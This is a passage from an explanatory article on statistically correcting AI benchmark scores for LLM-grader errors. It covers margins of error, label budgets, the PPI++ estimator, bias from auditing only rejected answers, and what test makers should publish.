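The margin of error depends on three samples: the test questions, the labelled correct answers and the labelled wrong ones. Let s be the measured score on n questions, a the corrected accuracy, r the recall measured on m₁ correct answers, and f the false-positive rate measured on m₀ wrong ones. Leaving out small adjustments, the formula that Lee and colleagues use for the standard error is

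√( s(1 − s)/n + a² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ) / (r − f)

The next table applies it to the 69.0% example, with 500 test questions. The margin is 1.96 standard errors, which gives a 95% interval.

| Labelled correct answers | Labelled wrong answers | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 80% ± 11.2 |
| 200 | 50 | 80% ± 7.2 |
| 200 | 200 | 80% ± 7.1 |
| 800 | 50 | 80% ± 5.8 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 80% ± 5.1 |

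About 200 correct answers are enough to place the recall between 80% and 90%. Halving that range takes about 800 correct answers. Labeling more wrong answers hardly helps, because they have little influence on a score this high. For a model that is usually wrong, most of the labels should go to wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which about 200 labels in total produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The measured score is 30%, the recall 90% and the false-positive rate 30%, so the corrected accuracy is exactly zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because accuracy can't be negative. With the same grader, a measured score of 70% and an unlimited number of test questions, 200 labels split evenly give an interval about 16 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points takes about 540 labels.

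*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a typical example of correcting for a grader's errors. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The study used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and repeatedly resampled both the papers and the error rates to account for uncertainty. The paper notes that the correction assumes the same rates across all the pairs. With only 70 similar pairs, the recall could be anywhere from about 79% to 95%.

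Comparing disciplines takes more labels than estimating a single score. Suppose the second discipline has a recall of 97%, and people label 200 correct and 50 wrong answers in each discipline. The measured gap of 9.6 points shrinks to zero after correction, as it should, but the margin of error on the difference is 8.6 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 5 points. If the test's makers want the same precision for each of five answer types in four disciplines, they need 4,000 labelled correct answers for every model whose answers the grader treats differently. Most makers would have to merge answer types with similar error rates.

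Human labels sometimes give a more precise estimate of accuracy on their own than when they are used to correct the grader. If people label 250 randomly chosen answers and find 200 of them correct, the estimated accuracy is 80% ± 5.0, a smaller margin than the ± 7.2 in the table. In the second discipline, where the grader is more reliable, the corrected score has a margin of 4.6 points, slightly smaller than the labels alone would give. So the correction helps least where the grader is least reliable. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods for seven judges on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and the corrected verdicts never had a smaller margin of error than the human labels alone would have had.

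Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's score on the whole test − grader's score on the sample)

Suppose people mark 78% of the sample correct, while the grader marks 67% of the sample and 69% of the whole test correct. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest, so the estimate for the whole test should be higher than 78%. The weight λ is about 0.6 for this grader, which gives 78 + 0.6 × (69 − 67) = 79.2%. For a grader that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. The method needs labels for each model. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

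### Why rejected answers are not enough

Auditors often review only the answers a grader rejected, because developers complain about those. In the 69.0% example, the grader's verdicts on 1,000 answers would look like this.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 680 | 10 | 690 |
| Rejected | 120 | 190 | 310 |

Someone who reviews all 310 rejected answers finds 120 correct ones and raises the score from 69% to 81%, one point too high. This error is harmless only because the grader accepts few wrong answers. If it accepted 40% of them, it would count 80 wrong answers as correct, and the same review would raise the score from 76% to 88%, eight points too high. The reviewer would see no sign of the error, because the review covers only rejected answers.

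Labels on accepted answers alone are no better, because they leave out the correct answers that the grader rejected. Labeling a random sample from each row makes it possible to estimate the total number of correct answers. Here, 98.6% of the 690 accepted answers and 38.7% of the 310 rejected ones are correct, which makes 800. These percentages can't be reused for another model, even if the grader treats both models alike, because they depend on the model's true accuracy. For a model with a true accuracy of 10%, only 65% of the accepted answers would be correct.

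The samples also have to be random within each row, not limited to disputed answers as in SCI-VerifyBench.

### What to publish with the scores

Reporting scores by both discipline and answer type would show that the gap between physics and chemistry in the opening example is false. The model scores 65% on formulas and 79% on numbers in both subjects, and only the totals differ. If readers also have the grader's recall and false-positive rate for each answer type, and the number of labels used to estimate them, they can correct the scores for grading errors.

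Test makers should name the exact version of the grader and publish its prompt. When Chernyshev and colleagues replaced a simple prompt with one that listed the steps to follow, Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 score as a judge rose from 69.8 to 81.5, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 68.2 to 61.0. The scores of the reasoning models they tested hardly changed, so the prompt may matter less with current graders, but nobody can check this if the prompt is secret. For rule-based graders, test makers should report the software version and its settings.

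Tolerances and conventions belong in the questions as well as in the report. Otherwise a solver can't know whether the grader will accept 104 m when the reference answer is 100 m, or "carvone" when it is (R)-carvone.

If a report includes the verdict on each question and the models' full responses, others can regrade the test without running the models again. Publishing this material conflicts with keeping the answers secret. CritPt's server accepts only complete sets of answers to all 70 challenges, allows ten submissions a day and returns a single score, so that nobody can find the answers by trial and error. These restrictions also prevent outsiders from finding the grader's mistakes. The makers could give the verdicts to a few auditors under an agreement, or publish the verdicts on a question once they retire it.

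Scoring the same answers with a second automated grader is an easy way to test whether a gap between disciplines is real. The second grader should work differently from the first, because two language models of the same family may make the same mistakes. If physics trails chemistry by nine points under a rule-based grader but by only two under a language model, most of the gap depends on the choice of grader, and people should grade some of the answers the two disagree on. They should also grade some the two agree on, since both can be wrong.

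Fiedler recommends weakening the claim when the error rates look bad, rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. In the example, the test makers could report that the model scored 69% and 79% in the two disciplines, that the grader missed 15% and 3% of correct answers, and that they found no clear difference in ability.
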